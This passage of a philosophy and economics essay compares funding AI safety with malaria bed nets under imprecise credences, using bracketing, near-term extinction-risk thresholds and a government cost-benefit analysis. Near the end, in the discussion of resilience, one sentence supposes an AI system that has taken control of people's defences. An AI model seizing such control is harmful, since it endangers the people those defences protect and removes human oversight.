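Option A is better for the first person whatever happens. It is better for the second only if the probability of X is above 2/3, and for the third only if that probability is below 1/3. Bottom-up bracketing drops the second and third people and chooses A. But the total for all three is 20 with B and 11 with A, whether or not X is true. Top-down bracketing therefore keeps everyone and chooses B.

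Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version because it never picks an option with a lower total on every function. But it can give odd results. If we add a fourth person who gets 1 from A and nothing from B, top-down bracketing favours A for the first two people alone and for the last two alone, but B for all four. It can also leave the choice undecided. If A helps one person only when X is true, and B helps another person by the same amount only when X is false, each person is a largest comparable group, and the two groups favour different options.

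Both versions can rank three options in a circle, because different people drop out of different comparisons. Kollin and colleagues answer that a donor can first discard any plan with a step that is worse in total than an available alternative, then use bracketing only on the remaining plans. Nobody could then lead her through a series of trades to a worse result. But they suspect that this procedure sometimes fails to recommend gathering information when it should, which would be a serious fault for a donor deciding whether to fund research.

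### People who may never exist

*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), a pseudonymous entry in the 2026 competition on cluelessness, defends the bottom-up version. It argues that reasons to help come from individual people. In the case above, the first person could object if we chose B, but the second and third could not object to either choice, given what we know. The essay concludes that we should choose A, since one person gives us a reason for it and nobody gives us a reason against it.

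Treating people as the basic units also answers a worry DiGiovanni raised about the whole approach. A donor might say that nets clearly save children and that she is clueless about everything else, but she could equally say this about nets clearly making one vast and happy future less likely. The two descriptions support different donations. Impartial Partially replies that we can't choose which effects to set aside. We consider everything that might happen to a person over their life, and leave that person out only if neither option is better for them overall.

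The essay tied for second place, and Aldred and Tremlett give the judges' comments. Mogensen doubted that the principle favours A at all. Suppose we call whoever would receive 20 under B "Twiggy". Twiggy is the third person if X is true and the second if it is false, and gets nothing from A in either case, so A is certain to be worse for Twiggy. One could answer that Twiggy is a description and not a person, but we can only pick out people in the far future by descriptions such as "the first child born in Oslo in 2150", and bracketing is supposed to deal with those people.

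Clifton, who co-wrote the original paper, found the essay compelling but asked about people who will exist only if we choose a particular option. Suppose Alice will have a happy life if we choose A and will never be born if we choose B. If never existing counts as zero for her, A is better for her and she stays in the sum. So do enormous numbers of other possible people, some better off under A and others under B, and the total would probably be incomparable again. If we say instead that existing and not existing are incomparable for her, she drops out, but this seems to conflict with the idea that each person's own interests should count.

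*Impartial Partially* rejects the claim that someone who never exists has a welfare of zero, but argues that if Alice would suffer terribly, that would still be a reason against A. It accepts that either choice is permissible if A would also save someone from malaria and we don't know how likely Alice is to suffer terribly. DiGiovanni agrees that a correct theory may sometimes give no verdict, but thinks this undermines the essay's claim to guide action. He also expects bed nets to be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, with no way to tell which matters more.

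Dividing the future by place and time avoids some of this trouble. A square kilometre in the year 3000 may contain one happy person if Shivani buys nets and a different happy person if she doesn't. She has no idea which choice is better for that place, so she can leave it out of her comparison. Clifton thinks this version is much more likely to guide action, but admits that places don't seem to matter morally in the way people do.

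A commenter on the essay, Toby Crisford, described a case in which bracketing seems to ignore an obvious harm. An act gives you a snack now, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in a hundred years, and has large long-run effects that you can't assess. Those unknown effects might make up for the injury, so bracketing leaves the victim out of the comparison and implies that you should eat the snack. If the effect on the victim's whole life really is unclear, the essay's author accepts that result as far as welfare goes, but thinks we have other moral reasons not to leave glass where it will cut someone.

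### AI safety for people alive before 2100

Kollin and colleagues conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits. They think our actions affect civilisation's long-term fate in such complex ways that efforts to improve it may backfire. For example, drawing attention to a catastrophic risk might show malicious people how to cause harm.

AI safety doesn't drop out automatically, however, since an AI catastrophe in the next few decades would kill the children whom the nets had saved. To count only this danger, Shivani can use the two outcomes that Thornley suggested in the thread under Masrani's post: humanity goes extinct before 2100, or it doesn't. Suppose that extinction would cost 8 billion lives and that she sets aside everything after 2100. At $3,500 a life, $1 billion spent on nets saves about 286,000 people. The same sum spent on AI safety does equal good if it lowers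 the probability of extinction by

286,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 ≈ 0.000036

which is 0.0036 percentage points. To get a minimum value for reducing the risk from these outcomes, Thornley had to assume that the future after 2100 would not be bad on balance. Bracketing doesn't need the assumption, because it sets the later future aside whether it would be good or bad.

Greaves and MacAskill's 2019 estimate falls short of this threshold. They supposed that $1 billion would lower the risk by 0.001 percentage points, which would save only 80,000 lives if we leave out everyone after 2100. On that count, Shivani's $10,000 would save 0.8 lives if spent on AI safety and 2.9 if spent on nets.

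A higher estimate of the danger can reverse the result. The next table uses the tournament medians for extinction from AI by 2100, together with Greaves and MacAskill's minimum of 0.1%.

| Risk from AI | Lives saved if $1 billion removes 1% of the risk | Share of the risk it must remove to match nets |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (experts) | 2.4 million | 0.12% |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | 304,000 | 0.94% |
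| 0.1% (Greaves and MacAskill's minimum) | 80,000 | 3.6% |

When Shivani counted 10¹⁵ future lives, the gap between the experts' and the superforecasters' figures hardly affected her choice. If she counts only 8 billion people, AI safety does more than eight times as much good as nets on the experts' figure, but only about 6% more on the superforecasters'. Leaving out the vast future removes her least certain input, but she now needs much better estimates of the other two.

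A donor who counts only people now alive should give late catastrophes less weight than the figure of 8 billion implies, because a catastrophe in 2090 would mostly kill people who have not yet been born. She may also care about years of life. If a child saved by a bed net gains sixty years, and the average victim of extinction would lose forty, the threshold rises to about 0.0054 percentage points.

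### A range of effects before 2100

Shivani may have only a range for how much the money would change the risk. The table gives four invented ranges for the effect of $1 billion, assuming that nets don't affect the risk of extinction before 2100.

| Change in extinction risk, in percentage points | Lives saved by AI safety | Rules for ranges | Bracketing, either version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 0.004 to 0.05 | 320,000 to 4 million | AI safety | AI safety |
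| Falls by 0.001 to 0.01 | 80,000 to 800,000 | Disagree | Either |
| Between a rise of 0.001 and a fall of 0.01 | −80,000 to 800,000 | Disagree | Nets |
| Between a rise of 0.002 and a fall of 0.003 | −160,000 to 240,000 | Nets | Nets |

In the top row, AI safety saves more people than nets on every function, so maximality, E-admissibility, interval dominance, maximin and Hurwicz's rule all choose it. In the bottom row, they all choose nets. Robust satisficing makes the same choices, unless both options reach its target or both miss it. Shivani can compare the options in the bottom row because she limits the stakes. With 10¹⁵ lives at stake, the same uncertainty about whether AI work helps or harms would have left them incomparable.

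In the third row, bracketing requires Shivani to buy nets, even though the midpoint of the range for AI safety is 360,000 lives, well above 286,000. AI work might help or harm each person other than the children whom the nets would save, so bottom-up bracketing drops everyone but those children and chooses the nets. Top-down bracketing can include about 2.9 billion people before the total becomes incomparable, but every such group contains the children and favours the nets. Someone who finds this too cautious has a reason to prefer the Hurwicz rule, which chooses AI safety here if Shivani gives the best case a weight above 0.42.

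The third row may be the realistic one. Safety research could speed up AI development or make companies complacent within a few years, so it can be unclear whether it helps or harms even people alive today. Counting only the near term removes doubts about aliens and the value of distant civilisations, but not doubts about these near-term effects. Researchers can learn more about near-term effects by observing, for example, whether companies release riskier systems after adopting a safety technique, but they can't observe what happens in a million years.

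### A cost-benefit case for governments

Governments can ask whether preventing a catastrophe is worth the cost without comparing it with bed nets. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley (2024) argue that democratic governments can't base their policies on the value of the far future. Doing so could require them to cut pensions and medical care to pay for self-sufficient underground colonies, which voters would reject. Shulman and Thornley instead use standard cost-benefit analysis, with the United States as their example.

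Their programme covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. It includes vaccine prototypes, monitoring of waste water for new pathogens, arms-control measures, and research on AI safety and governance. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people, and make these cautious assumptions:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Cost of the programme over ten years | $400 billion |
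| Fall in the probability of a catastrophe that decade | 0.1 percentage points |
| An American's chance of dying in a catastrophe | at least 5/9 |
| US population | 330 million |
| Value of preventing one expected death | $7 million |
| Annual discount rate | 7% |

The $7 million comes from what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of death, they would together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The programme saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation, worth $1.27 trillion. Because the benefit may come only at the end of the decade, Shulman and Thornley discount it to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About $517 billion of that goes to Americans already alive. Shulman and Thornley consider a fall of 0.5 percentage points more realistic, and on their less cautious inputs the benefits are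 over 20 times the cost.

The cautious version breaks even if the programme lowers the risk by about 0.062 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley budget up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, which would pay for itself at about 0.0015 points. The programme can be a good use of American taxes and still be a poor use of money for a donor like Shivani, who could fund bed nets instead. Lowering the risk of a catastrophe that kills 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points saves 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, so the whole programme costs $80,000 per life saved, about 23 times as much as saving a life with nets.

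The weakest input is the reduction of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley support it by imagining an enormous set of worlds like ours, in which each feature we are unsure about occurs as often as our best evidence suggests. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds. Someone with imprecise credences would deny that our evidence determines how many worlds of each kind belong in the set. She can still support the programme if the reduction is above 0.062 points on every probability function in her representor.

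The pandemic measures don't depend on such a judgement. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion. Pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century, which is an annual risk of 1%. Lowering that risk to 0.8% is worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures cost. AI safety work and work on nuclear war have no comparable record to support them. Shulman and Thornley list measures against nuclear war but acknowledge that experts disagree about their effects.

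Their estimates of the risk from AI all predate ChatGPT. For the main one, published in 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord multiplied a 50% chance of human-level AI within a century by a 20% chance that it would cause an existential catastrophe, giving 10%. Combined with 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war, this gives a total risk of about 17% over a century, or 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. They also cite a 2021 report in which Joseph Carlsmith put the risk from advanced AI above 10% by 2070, and a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers in which the median estimate was 5%.

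The dates in these sources are more out of date than the levels of risk. In the 2022 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In AI Impacts' next survey, a year later, that date was 2047. The forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated how fast AI would improve. If advanced AI arrives sooner, more of Ord's 10% belongs in the next ten years. At a constant rate, only about one percentage point would fall in that decade, but if half of the total did, it would be five. A government would then have more risk to remove this decade, but that doesn't show that its programme would remove any. Nor can we tell from faster progress whether Ord's 20% was too high or too low.

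### Projects that the near-term case favours

Someone who cares mainly about people alive this century will not support all the projects that appeal to longtermists. A refuge that shelters 10,000 people through a catastrophe saves at most 10,000 lives in the near term, but longtermists value it because the survivors could rebuild, which may save the entire future. Shulman and Thornley therefore think governments should fund refuges only if citizens are willing to pay for the benefit to later generations. Research on which values AI systems should carry into space is also hard to justify by its near-term benefits. The near-term case is stronger for work on accidents and attacks that could happen soon.

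Improving conditions on factory farms is another near-term alternative to AI safety. It could help a very large number of animals within a few years, and a donor who counts animals might find that it does more good than giving to either AI safety or malaria nets. She would then also have to count the animals that people saved from malaria will eat when she assesses the nets.

### Policies that don't depend on one estimate

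Narayanan and Kapoor, who think governments should ignore estimates of extinction risk, recommend policies that would be useful whether that risk is high or negligible. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue for resilience, a society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. Their proposals include stronger defences against cyberattacks, systems for reporting AI incidents, and more technical expertise in government. They oppose limiting powerful AI to a few companies, because a failure at one of those companies could then do more damage.

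Resilience measures such as better cyber defence are worth something even if AI never threatens anyone's survival, so they can beat doing nothing on every probability function in a representor. But that isn't enough to make them the best option. A representor might contain two functions, one on which strict limits on AI do far more good than resilience and another on which bed nets do. Resilience could then be second best on both, and E-admissibility would exclude it. It might also do little to prevent extinction. People can recover from a power cut that an AI system causes, but resilience offers less protection against a system that has already taken control of their defences.

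The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research led by Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act before they have good evidence may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend particular policies. However, some mistakes are easier to reverse than others. A government can repeal a useless reporting rule, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its developer has published it for anyone to download. Reporting and testing requirements can also produce evidence about whether stricter rules would help, so a government has reason to start with them even if its advisers' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of a thousand.
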